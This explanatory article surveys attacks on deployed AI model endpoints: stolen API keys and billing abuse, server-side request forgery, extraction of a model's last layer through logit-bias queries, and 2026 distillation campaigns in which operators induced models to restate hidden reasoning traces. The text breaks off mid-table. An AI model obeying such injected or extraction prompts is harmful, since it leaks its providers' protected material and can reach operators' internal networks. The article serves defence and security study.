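# Blast radius of a compromised inference endpoint: what an attacker can reach through a deployed model API

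## What an inference endpoint is and what limits the damage

An inference endpoint is the network address, and the serving software behind it, through which a deployed AI model receives requests and returns outputs. Inference means running a trained model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through endpoints, which customers' programs call using an application programming interface (API) that defines the format of requests and responses. Anyone with the hardware can also run their own endpoint for a model whose files are free to download.

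Endpoints attract attackers because running a large model costs money on every request, so attackers can resell access to one. The machines behind an endpoint also hold valuable things such as keys to other services, text that other people have sent in, and the model itself. Security engineers call the extent of the harm from one break-in its blast radius, which for an inference endpoint means everything an attacker can take, spend, read or control from a given foothold before someone cuts them off. The blast radius depends mostly on which point along a request's path the attacker has compromised.

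### The path of a request

Take an invented shop that rents a model from a provider and puts a support chatbot on its website. A customer types a question.

1. The customer's browser sends the text to the shop's application. The application adds its standing instructions to the model, known as the system prompt, and perhaps the customer's recent orders.
2. The application passes all of this to a gateway, a server that holds keys to several model providers and forwards an organisation's requests to them. A small firm may do without a gateway and keep the key in the application. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a service on an account's behalf, and it works equally well for anyone who has a copy.
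3. The provider's authentication check looks up the key, finds the account it belongs to, and compares the request with the account's permissions and limits.
4. Serving software takes over. It splits the text into tokens, the units (often part of a word) in which providers count and bill model use, and it schedules the request alongside those of other customers. While it works it holds all their prompts in readable form. It often runs under a cloud role, an identity in a cloud account with permissions that software can use without a password. It also has network routes to storage, to neighbouring machines and sometimes to the open internet.
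5. A graphics processor computes the answer, one token at a time, from the model's weights. These are the learned numbers that make up the model, and whoever has them can run it without the endpoint.

The answer then returns along the same path, and the provider adds the tokens to the shop's bill. If the shop ran its own model, the last three steps would happen on its own machines, and it would have to do the checking itself.

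### Four positions for an attacker

An ordinary customer uses the endpoint through an account or a chat window that doesn't require one. They get what the endpoint returns to any caller, plus whatever they can infer from the answers.

The provider cannot distinguish an attacker using a stolen credential, usually a copied API key, from the victim. The attacker can use the service up to the victim's limits, at the victim's expense, and with any other permissions attached to the key. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) relays a warning from Google and its security firm Mandiant of fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day.

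Some servers require no credentials, so the owner has no account to limit or key to revoke. Callers use the owner's electricity and processor time, and may also find management functions that nobody meant to expose.

An attacker who can run code on the server has bypassed the authentication check and the limits. They can reach anything the serving process can read or use.

Each successive position gives an attacker more control, but not necessarily the ability to do more damage. A stolen key to a large company's account can easily do more damage than the takeover of a hobbyist's machine.

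### Authentication

Authentication determines who may call the endpoint and with what permissions. The permissions matter as much as the caller's identity, because a key that can only query one model exposes far less than a key that can also create new keys or raise a budget.

A server may also check credentials on some web addresses but not others. vLLM, an open-source serving program, lets an operator set an API key, but the server requires it only on certain groups of addresses, according to the *Security* page of the project's documentation. One address outside those groups, `/invocations`, gives the same access to the model without a key. Others let a caller pause the server or update the model's weights. An operator who tests the key on the usual address will see it work and could reasonably conclude that it protects the whole server.

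The documentation tells operators not to rely on the key alone. It recommends a reverse proxy, a separate server in front that forwards only requests to approved addresses and can do its own authentication, rate limiting and logging. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, the equivalent page for another serving program, also recommends a proxy for encryption and user authorisation.

### Network scope

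Network scope covers two things: which machines can reach the endpoint (inbound) and which machines the endpoint can reach (outbound).

The strictest inbound setting accepts connections only from the same computer, which OpenVINO suggests where nobody else needs access. A firewall that blocks everything except the API's port is more common. The firewall matters for vLLM because a model spread over several processors needs internal channels between them. The library vLLM uses for these channels sends messages unencrypted, accepts connections without checking who makes them, and by default may listen on every network the machine belongs to. Inbound limits can also stop a stolen key from working outside the network, so Unit 42, the security research and incident response arm of Palo Alto Networks, advises companies to set network boundaries where available.

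Outbound scope is easier to forget, but an endpoint can send requests as well as answer them. Many models accept images, and a caller can often send a web address instead of an image file, which the server then fetches. If the address belongs to an internal service, the caller has made the server send a request to a service that the caller could not reach directly. This is called server-side request forgery. An example from vLLM is 169.254.169.254, the address where cloud machines look up information about themselves, commonly including temporary credentials for their cloud role. The remedy is a list of permitted domains, plus a setting that stops the server from following redirects to other domains.

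Tool calling, which lets a model trigger outside actions such as running code, further widens what an endpoint can reach. One of vLLM's optional demonstration tools runs model-written code inside a container, a partly isolated compartment on the machine. The container has no network isolation by default, so a hostile prompt might induce the model to write code that reaches the operator's internal network.

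### Rate limits and the token bucket

A rate limit is a ceiling on requests, tokens or simultaneous calls in a given period. The common way to enforce one is the token bucket algorithm. Its name is unlucky in this setting, because the "tokens" in the bucket are permits and have nothing to do with text. The bucket has a capacity, B, and a refill rate, r. It works like this:

1. The bucket starts with B permits in it.
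2. New permits arrive at r per second. Once the bucket is full, any surplus is lost.
3. When a request comes in, the server works out its cost, c. Under a limit on requests, c is 1. Under a limit on text tokens, c is the number of tokens.
4. If the bucket holds at least c permits, the server removes them and lets the request through.
5. If it holds fewer, the server refuses, and the caller has to wait for the shortfall to refill, which takes the number of missing permits divided by r seconds.

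Suppose, for example, that the capacity B is 10 requests and the refill rate r is 1 per second. After a quiet spell, a caller can send a burst of up to 10 requests, the full capacity. The eleventh fails, and from then on one request gets through per second. At most B + rT requests can pass in any T seconds, so the limit is 70 in the first minute and 60 in each minute of steady use after that. The long-run total therefore depends mainly on the refill rate.

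Anthropic's *Rate limits* documentation for its Claude models describes a system of this kind and warns that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second. Anthropic sets separate limits for requests, input tokens and output tokens, and a caller who exceeds any of them gets an error. It estimates a request's input tokens when the request begins and then corrects the estimate. It counts output tokens as the model produces them, because the length of an answer isn't known in advance.

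### How much an attacker can run up

With a rate limit in place, the loss has an upper bound:

loss ≤ permitted rate × value per unit × time until cut-off

Suppose an account may use 1 million tokens a minute, a million tokens cost $10, and a thief has the key for three hours before the owner revokes it. The loss is at most 1 × $10 × 180 minutes, or $1,800, plus up to $10 for the initial bucketful if the bucket holds a minute's allowance. If the owner notices only when the bill arrives 30 days later, the maximum at the same rate and price rises to $432,000. Time is usually the least limited of the three factors, and ordinary billing does little to shorten it. Unit 42 notes that many providers set no limit on the tokens an account can consume and simply total the usage at the end of a cycle, so a victim may learn of the theft only after enormous use.

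A rate limit that counts only requests is weak because requests vary so much in size. A limit of 60 requests a minute allows 6,000 tokens a minute if each request uses 100 tokens, and 6 million if each uses 100,000. At the hypothetical price above, the first case costs 6 cents a minute, or about $86 a day, and the second costs $60 a minute, or $86,400 a day.

Other API features let a single request create even more work. By default, vLLM lets a caller request up to 16,384 independent answers to one prompt. A very large number can exhaust the machine's memory and make the server unavailable to everyone else. For public servers, its documentation suggests a limit of perhaps 64 or 128 to "limit the blast radius of a single request". Anthropic's service for bulk jobs accepts up to 100,000 items in one batch, but the company also limits how many items can wait in the queue, so that limit reflects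 the amount of work submitted.

Token limits track spending much better, though not exactly. Anthropic lets customers store a repeated prompt, such as a long document, and reuse it at a reduced price. Reused input does not count towards the default input limit. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute processes 10 million, because 8 million come from storage. The customer still pays for those 8 million. Each model or group of models also has its own limits, so a thief can use several in parallel. Under the standard limits, an account can use between eight and nine times as many tokens a minute across all models as on Claude Opus 5.5 alone.

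A spending cap avoids these problems because it limits spending directly. A true cap stops use once a set amount has been spent, rather than only sending an alert. With a monthly cap, a thief can spend no more than what remains of that month's allowance, but if still unnoticed when the next month begins, they can start on the new allowance. All of Anthropic's standard accounts have a monthly cap. The table applies the company's published limits for Claude Opus 5.5 to invented prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, assuming the thief runs only that model, as fast as the limits allow.

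| Account tier | Input tokens a minute | Output tokens a minute | Cost a minute (invented prices) | Monthly cap | Time to reach the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2 million | 400,000 | $16 | $500 | 31 minutes |
| Build | 5 million | 1 million | $40 | $1,000 | 25 minutes |
| Scale | 10 million | 2 million | $80 | $200,000 | about 42 hours |

A real thief would probably be somewhat slower at first, since Anthropic may also refuse requests after a sharp jump in use. On the two smaller tiers, the monthly cap would still stop the thief before almost any owner reacted. From Build to Scale, the token limits double but the cap rises two-hundredfold, so the owner's reaction time matters again. Organisations above the Scale tier have no standard monthly cap and arrange their limits with Anthropic.

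When an account reaches its tier's monthly spending cap, Anthropic pauses it until the first day of the next month unless the customer obtains a higher limit. A thief who uses up a $500 cap on the second of the month therefore also takes the victim's product offline. Customers can limit this damage by dividing their account into workspaces with lower limits, so that one leaked key does not use up the whole account's allowance.

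### Running up the bill of a public chatbot

The gap between counting requests and counting tokens also hurts companies that haven't lost a key. Anyone can use a support chatbot, its owner pays for every token, and a general-purpose model behind it can do many tasks unrelated to support. Amazon, for instance, says its shopping assistant (called Rufus until May 2026) draws on general models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

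A CIO.com article, *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), reproduced examples of Amazon's customer service bot writing code for the Fibonacci sequence or supplying a recipe for spaghetti bolognese. Nik Kale of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, told the magazine that an ordinary support question uses 200 to 300 tokens and a coding request easily more than 2,000, or roughly ten times the cost. Counting conversations does not reveal this difference. If 5 in every 100 conversations cost ten times the normal amount, they make up about a third of the bill. That is consistent with analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia's estimate in the same article that 5–8% of traffic can consume a quarter or more of the spending.

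Commentators disagree about whether this amounts to much money. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group doubted that many people would bother, given that ChatGPT has a free version. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner noted that most large organisations either pay a flat rate or run their own models, so each unit is worth almost nothing until the capacity runs out. On the first point, Kale said that free services soon cut off heavy users and that company chatbots have no rate limit. The sceptics seem to be right about people typing by hand. At $10 per million tokens, a 2,000-token answer costs two cents, so it would take 50,000 answers to lose $1,000.

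A program can query an endpoint as fast as the endpoint permits, while a person might ask only a few questions an hour. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported that one developer worked out how the support bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle exchanged messages with its server, and that another connected the bot to a coding program, which can send requests all day. Chipotle disputes the basis of the story. It told CIO.com that a viral post showing the bot writing code was doctored, and that the bot does not use generative AI and cannot write code. Gizmodo says that Chipotle altered its product to stop the reuse. These accounts conflict, so the case is poor evidence of what that bot could do, but the method is not specific to it.

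Losses are better documented at ChatPRD, a small AI service for product managers run by Claire Vo. *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder* (Vo, 2026) puts the cost at tens of thousands of dollars over a year. Abusers signed up for repeated free trials, resold promotional codes, relayed the product to other users, and attached a tool that kept it computing around the clock. Repeated sign-ups undermine a rate limit because it applies to each account separately, so the total permitted rate grows with the number of accounts, which has no ceiling when accounts are free. Vo eventually ended free trials.

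OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for AI applications, traces financial loss, denial of service and model cloning to the same weakness, an application that allows excessive and uncontrolled use. The entry was tenth in 2025 and is sixth in the 2026 edition as listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

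All the available defences have drawbacks. A ceiling on tokens per answer cuts off some legitimate long answers, and an abuser can get round it by splitting a task into parts. A second model that screens the questions adds expense and perhaps delay. Kale prefers to watch token use per conversation and flag conversations that do not resemble support. A cap on the whole chatbot limits the owner's loss in each billing period, but one determined abuser can use it up and leave real customers without support.

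### Where the bound does not hold

The formula assumes that harm builds up a unit at a time, as it does with a bill. A secret does not leak that way. If a single request makes the server fetch the credentials of its own cloud role, the attacker has everything those credentials open after one call, and a limit of 60 requests a minute or of one an hour would have made no difference. Cutting the attacker off afterwards does not undo the loss either. The owner can replace a stolen key, but nobody can recall a prompt that an outsider has read or weights that an outsider has copied in full. For a secret of this kind, only authentication and network scope help, because they can stop the first request from succeeding. (Weights are large files, so the speed of the outgoing connection does matter until the copy is complete.)

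The formula also assumes that the owner's limits stay in place. Unit 42 describes attackers who obtain privileged developer accounts and use them to create new API keys, remove billing limits, and disable usage alerts and logging. Where rate limits apply to the whole account, as at Anthropic, extra keys do not raise the permitted rate, but they can let the attacker keep access after the owner revokes the first key. Without alerts or logs, the theft is likely to go unnoticed for longer. A spending cap is therefore reliable only if the accounts that can change it are secure, and Unit 42 advises companies to review all of those accounts as well as set a cap.

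## Recovering part of a model through ordinary queries

In March 2024, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and three universities showed that ordinary customer access had been enough to copy one layer of weights from each of two commercial OpenAI models for less than $20 in fees.

Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters or architecture from its outputs. Distillation is a looser kind of copying, in which someone trains a new model to imitate the original's outputs without learning its weights.

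The idea goes back to Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, who attacked the prediction services of BigML and Amazon. These services returned a confidence score with each answer. In a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, the confidence p for an input x satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

where w and b are the secret parameters. Every query therefore gives the attacker one linear equation, and 21 suitable queries are enough to solve for 20 weights and a constant. The obvious countermeasure was to return less information, though an attacker who sees only the predicted label can still train an imitation.

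Other researchers extended extraction to small neural networks, but commercial language models presented more obstacles. They accept text, so an attacker can't make tiny numerical changes to an input and watch the result. They also contain components that the earlier attacks couldn't handle, round their outputs, and are orders of magnitude larger. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, got around these obstacles by starting with the model's last step, which is a plain matrix multiplication.

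### The rank argument

A language model first turns a prompt into a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h. The number d is the model's hidden size, or width. The model then computes

z = Wh

W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and d columns. Each entry of z is a logit, the raw score the model gives one possible next token. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

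The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden size d. LLaMA 65B, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 8,192. Its logit vectors have 32,000 entries, but these all depend on the same 8,192 numbers, so the possible logit vectors lie in an 8,192-dimensional subspace.

An attacker can measure the dimension of the slice as follows:

1. Send n different prompts and record the full logit vector for each.
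2. Put these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Since each column is W times some hidden vector, Q = WH, where the columns of H are the n unknown hidden vectors.
3. Find the rank of Q, the number of its columns that are linearly independent. A product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors, so the rank of Q is at most d. With at least d sufficiently varied prompts, it is exactly d.

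The last step uses the singular value decomposition, which factors Q into UΣVᵀ. The diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank. On a real model, rounding errors leave small values where the zeros should be, so the attacker looks for the largest drop, measured as the ratio between one singular value and the next. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047.

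The same decomposition recovers W up to an unknown invertible d×d matrix G, since the first d columns of UΣ equal WG. The attacker can't determine G from the logits by this method, because a model with the matrix WG and hidden vectors G⁻¹h would produce identical outputs.

### A toy model with four tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and d = 2. Prompts A, B and C produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). The attacker sees only the last three columns of this table.

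| Token | Row of W (secret) | Logit, prompt A | Logit, prompt B | Logit, prompt C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| no | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| maybe | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| stop | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Column C is column B minus column A, so the third prompt adds nothing new. The singular values are about 8.9, 4.0 and 0. Two are non-zero, so d = 2, and further prompts would only add zeros.

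The attacker can use columns A and B as a copy of W, with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). These differ from the secret rows, but they equal W multiplied by a G with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). In both versions, the row for "maybe" is the sum of the rows for "yes" and "no", and the row for "stop" is twice "yes" minus "no". The attacker can use these relations to calculate missing logits. If a new prompt gives "yes" a logit of 4 and "no" a logit of 1, then the logit for "maybe" must be 5 and the logit for "stop" must be 7.

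### Getting full logits from a restricted API

No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned whole logit vectors. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the softmax probabilities, for only the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Log-probabilities give customers some idea of how confident the model is, and biases let them ban or encourage a word, but the combination of the two features exposed the model.

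A log-probability is a logit minus a constant that is the same for every token in that response. If the attacker subtracts one log-probability from another, the constant disappears and the difference between the two logits remains. The bias brings tokens from outside the top five into view. If R is the most likely token and the attacker adds a large bias B to some token i, then

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

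where yᵢ and y_R are the log-probabilities that come back. In the toy model, prompt A gives "stop" the lowest logit, 0, and "maybe" the highest, 3. A bias of 10 lifts "stop" to 10, the two log-probabilities now differ by 7, and subtracting the bias leaves −3, which is correct. The attacker never learns the absolute level of the logits, but softmax ignores it anyway.

Each request reveals four new logits this way, since the reference token occupies the fifth place. Recovering the logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 requests per prompt. Finding only the hidden size takes fewer requests, because the rank argument still works on any subset of slightly more than d tokens.

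Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness. They also noticed that an attacker who has collected d full vectors can compute the rest of any new vector from d of its values, as in the toy model. They estimated that this would take about 800 requests per vector for a model resembling gpt-3.5-turbo.

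### What the attack recovered and what it cost

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission in advance to attack five models, and later confirmed that every hidden size they found was correct.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
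| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team extracted the last layer only from ada and babbage. After they aligned their copy with the real weights W using the best possible d×d matrix, the typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In their tests on open models, random weights gave an error of about 0.02. The paper's estimate of under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo applies to the "instruct" version, and the chat version would have cost four times as much.

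At OpenAI's request, the team did not publish the widths of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate for another version of gpt-3.5-turbo the same month. Their singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650, and they guessed that the true width was 4,096, partly because designers like powers of two and partly because corrupted responses can only raise the apparent rank. From the width they guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters per token. This second guess is much less secure because it assumes that the model had ordinary proportions, and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, could be far larger in total.

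### How much of a model this is

With a vocabulary of 50,000 and d = 1,024, W has about 51 million entries. A standard transformer layer has roughly 12d² weights, or 12.6 million at this width, so 24 layers hold about 300 million more. W would then be about a seventh of the model. This share falls quickly as models grow, because W grows in proportion to d while each transformer layer grows in proportion to d². In LLaMA 65B, W has about 262 million entries, or 0.4% of the total.

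The attack recovered none of the other layers. The earlier layers compute the hidden vector that W needs as its input, so an attacker who extracts only W can't run the model, unlike one who copies the whole weight file from a server. The method has no obvious extension to the next layer down, because it relies on the last step being linear and everything before that involves nonlinear functions. The team's companion web page, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the answer "Probably not" to the question of whether the attack could be extended to the entire model.

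Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. It is useful to a competitor mainly because it reveals the hidden size, which gives a rough idea of the size of the whole model. The hidden size is a trade secret, but a minor one compared with the model's abilities.

### What the providers changed

The team found the method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected providers that December. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered token biases, so its models were not vulnerable.

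OpenAI's customers noticed the change before they knew the reason. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user reported that biases still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the log-probabilities returned. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user pointed out that customers could now see the top 20 log-probabilities, up from 5. However, they could no longer choose which tokens' log-probabilities they saw. The rank argument needs logits for the same large set of tokens under many prompts, and the top 20 for each prompt don't supply that.

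Separating the two features increased the number of requests the attack needed but did not prevent it. An attacker who sees no log-probabilities can still find a token's logit by raising and lowering its bias until the model's choice changes. The best version of this attack took 3.7 requests per logit, about 15 times the 0.25 needed with the top five log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues judged that removing log-probabilities from an API would not be enough, but that removing token biases would be effective, because nobody at the time knew how to recover full outputs without them.

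Providers could also have changed the model. Finlayson and colleagues noted that a design that did not confine the logits to a smaller space would prevent the attack completely, but the provider would have to train a new model. Carlini and colleagues suggested padding the last layer with fake dimensions, and showed that this could make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide instead of its real 768. Adding noise to the logits would also work, but would make the answers somewhat less useful. Storing weights at lower precision, which many companies already do to save memory, made no meaningful difference to the attack in a test on LLaMA 7B.

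Removing log-probabilities altogether would hurt honest customers, who can use them to check whether a provider has quietly altered a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that detects changes as small as a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 or more for methods that rely on text. But full outputs also make distillation easier and can help an attacker reconstruct hidden prompts, so a short list of log-probabilities that customers can't control seems a reasonable compromise.

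Providers still differ in what their APIs expose. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model APIs, returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities. Many of these endpoints served open models, whose weights anyone can download, so there was nothing to extract. Others served xAI's models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter norm, in which most commercial providers reveal only the log-probability of the token the model produced and accept no biases.

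### Extraction under the stricter rules

Ellis and colleagues designed their attack, NightVision, for that stricter norm. Since the caller can't choose which token's log-probability to see, they make the model produce almost every token by chance. They send short strings of random characters from sets such as Arabic, Braille and emoji, which spread the model's probability over many possible next tokens, and sample the next token up to a million times per string. They then keep the tokens that were sampled for every prompt in a large set, and apply a version of the rank argument to their log-probabilities. To estimate the number of layers, they time the model's responses to long prompts, because that time grows with both depth and width.

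On 32 open models, the attack's estimates of hidden size were off by 23% on average. They were exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%. The attack typically used about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at a hypothetical price of $1 per million. That is expensive for a rough estimate of width, especially since the attack was not tested on a closed commercial model. A cheaper approach by Li (2026) needs only text. The attacker asks the model obscure factual questions and compares its score with those of open models of known size. If that works well, restricting log-probabilities will not hide a model's approximate size.

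A single response can leak small details about a model, such as the number format in which it computes its logits. Zhang, Rando and colleagues recovered this format in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. Softmax shifts all the logits by the same constant, so they searched for a shift that turned all 20 log-probabilities back into numbers the format can represent. The method indicated that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

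Narrowing down the unknown matrix G has proved much harder. Most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, so each model's logit vectors lie on a high-dimensional ellipsoid. The shape of the ellipsoid determines W up to a rotation. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimated that the necessary queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters. They roughly extrapolated that fitting the ellipsoid for the 70-billion-parameter model would then take thousands of years of computation, since the work grows with the sixth power of d.

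Two papers from 2026 target a model's inner layers. In January, *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra et al., 2026) showed how to recover, in a simplified setting, the weights of attention, the component that lets a model relate one token to others. By December, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) had recovered a complete transformer block, which is one full layer with its attention, normalisation and feed-forward network. The largest block recovered had just over a million parameters and took fewer than half a query per parameter. Even when the target computed in a coarse 16-bit format, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1%.

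This removes two of the obstacles that protected language models in 2024, the awkward components and the rounded outputs, but the others remain. The attacker here knows the architecture, feeds the block arbitrary vectors of numbers instead of text, and reads the full output vector. A customer of a commercial API can do none of this, and the block they want is one of dozens. Zheng and colleagues list one attack on several layers at once, but it worked on small synthetic models and needed even more detailed outputs, at very high precision. Extraction of a whole commercial model through its API therefore still looks remote, although the theory has advanced considerably in a year.

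### Rate limits and paying customers

A rate limit makes extraction slower but no more expensive, because the price depends on how many tokens the attacker buys. The table is based on the largest number of requests each attack would need and a hypothetical limit of 10,000 requests a minute.

| Target | Requests (at most) | Time at 10,000 a minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden size of ada | 2 million | 3 hours |
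| Last layer of ada | 20 million | 33 hours |
| Hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo | 40 million | 3 days |
| Last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo | 400 million | 4 weeks |
| Hidden size by NightVision | 20 billion | almost 4 years |

A wait of a few days or weeks wouldn't deter a patient competitor, but four years probably would. The four-year figure assumes that each request returns one answer. If an API lets callers ask for 128 answers to the same prompt and counts that as one request, the wait falls to 11 days, so a limit meant to slow extraction has to count answers rather than requests.

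Most of the harm also comes at one point, whereas a stolen key's bill grows steadily. With fewer than d logit vectors, an attacker knows only that the hidden size is at least the number collected. Slightly more than d vectors reveal it exactly, and the rest of the attack adds little. A limit therefore helps only if it stops the attacker before that point. Carlini and colleagues considered such a limit, a cap on the number of biased requests anyone may send about the same prompt. They pointed out that the provider would have to track every customer's prompts, which raises privacy problems, and that the cap would reveal the hidden size if the provider based it on the model's actual hidden size.

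Authentication does little to prevent this attack, because the attacker is a paying customer using the service as documented. It does give the provider a record of who sent each query, and millions of very short prompts with systematically changing biases should stand out. Carlini and colleagues were wary of relying on detection, since attackers have often defeated similar detectors. A customer can also get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts, as with ChatPRD's free trials, which also makes each account's traffic less suspicious.

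## Copying a model's abilities with thousands of accounts

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and three US government agencies accused Chinese AI companies of training their own models on answers from American models, a practice called distillation, on a very large scale. The Chinese companies allegedly collected the answers through networks of accounts that each sent few requests to the endpoint.

### How answers become training data

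Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described knowledge distillation in 2015. In their method a smaller "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible output. Commercial APIs now reveal few of those probabilities or none. As the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explained in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, people now use the word for something simpler, which needs only text:

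1. The developer gathers a large set of prompts, usually aimed at a skill such as coding.
2. A program sends them to the teacher and stores each prompt with its answer.
3. The developer throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see if it works.
4. The student predicts each stored answer one token at a time, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's tokens more probable.

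The last step minimises the loss

L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is token number t of the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student gives that token. If the student gives the right token a probability of 20%, the token adds 1.61 to the loss (using natural logarithms). Once training has raised the probability to 60%, it adds only 0.51. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning.

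LawAI, a legal research institute, also counts it as distillation when a stronger model grades a student model's work. The student attempts a task, the stronger model judges the attempt, and reinforcement learning makes well-judged behaviour more likely. The stronger model may then output only a score, which does not resemble a copied answer.

### Why reasoning traces are valuable

Current models usually write out their intermediate working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. For example, a model might be asked how much a baker earns from 96 rolls sold in boxes of 8 at $5 a box. A student model that sees only the answer learns to give $60. If it also sees the trace, which divides 96 by 8 to get 12 boxes and then multiplies by $5, it practices a method it can use on other problems.

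Providers therefore tend to show customers a summary and keep the full trace hidden or encrypted. To test how much protection this gives, OpenAI trained copies of one student model on either a strong teacher's exact traces or the summaries and final answers that customers see. The copies trained on exact traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to a Chinese news article, 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

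In much of the activity the companies reported, operators were trying to extract this hidden text. Some asked the model to write its reasoning into the visible answer. Others saved the protected record of the reasoning from one conversation and got the model to restate it in another. One laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, and the laboratory then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

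### The campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of getting round this restriction with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. It attributed about four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) extended the accusations to seven laboratories. All the figures in the table are minimums.

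| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
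| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | – |

These numbers depend heavily on when Anthropic counted. In a June letter to two US senators, described in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. Its September total for an overlapping period is five times as large. The number of exchanges also differs from the number of training examples, because Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

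On 30 September, OpenAI reported a smaller campaign aimed at the model's internal record of working through a task, which the company's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls protected reasoning. The operators induced the model to reproduce this text, without breaking the encryption or entering a database. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI noticed low-level activity on 1 July, then saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when the company says it fully stopped the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

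The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made similar accusations the same month in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

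### What a limit per account can do

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. At 60 requests a minute, an account could send its share in just over 11 minutes. The other cases with published figures are similar.

| Activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account | Per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
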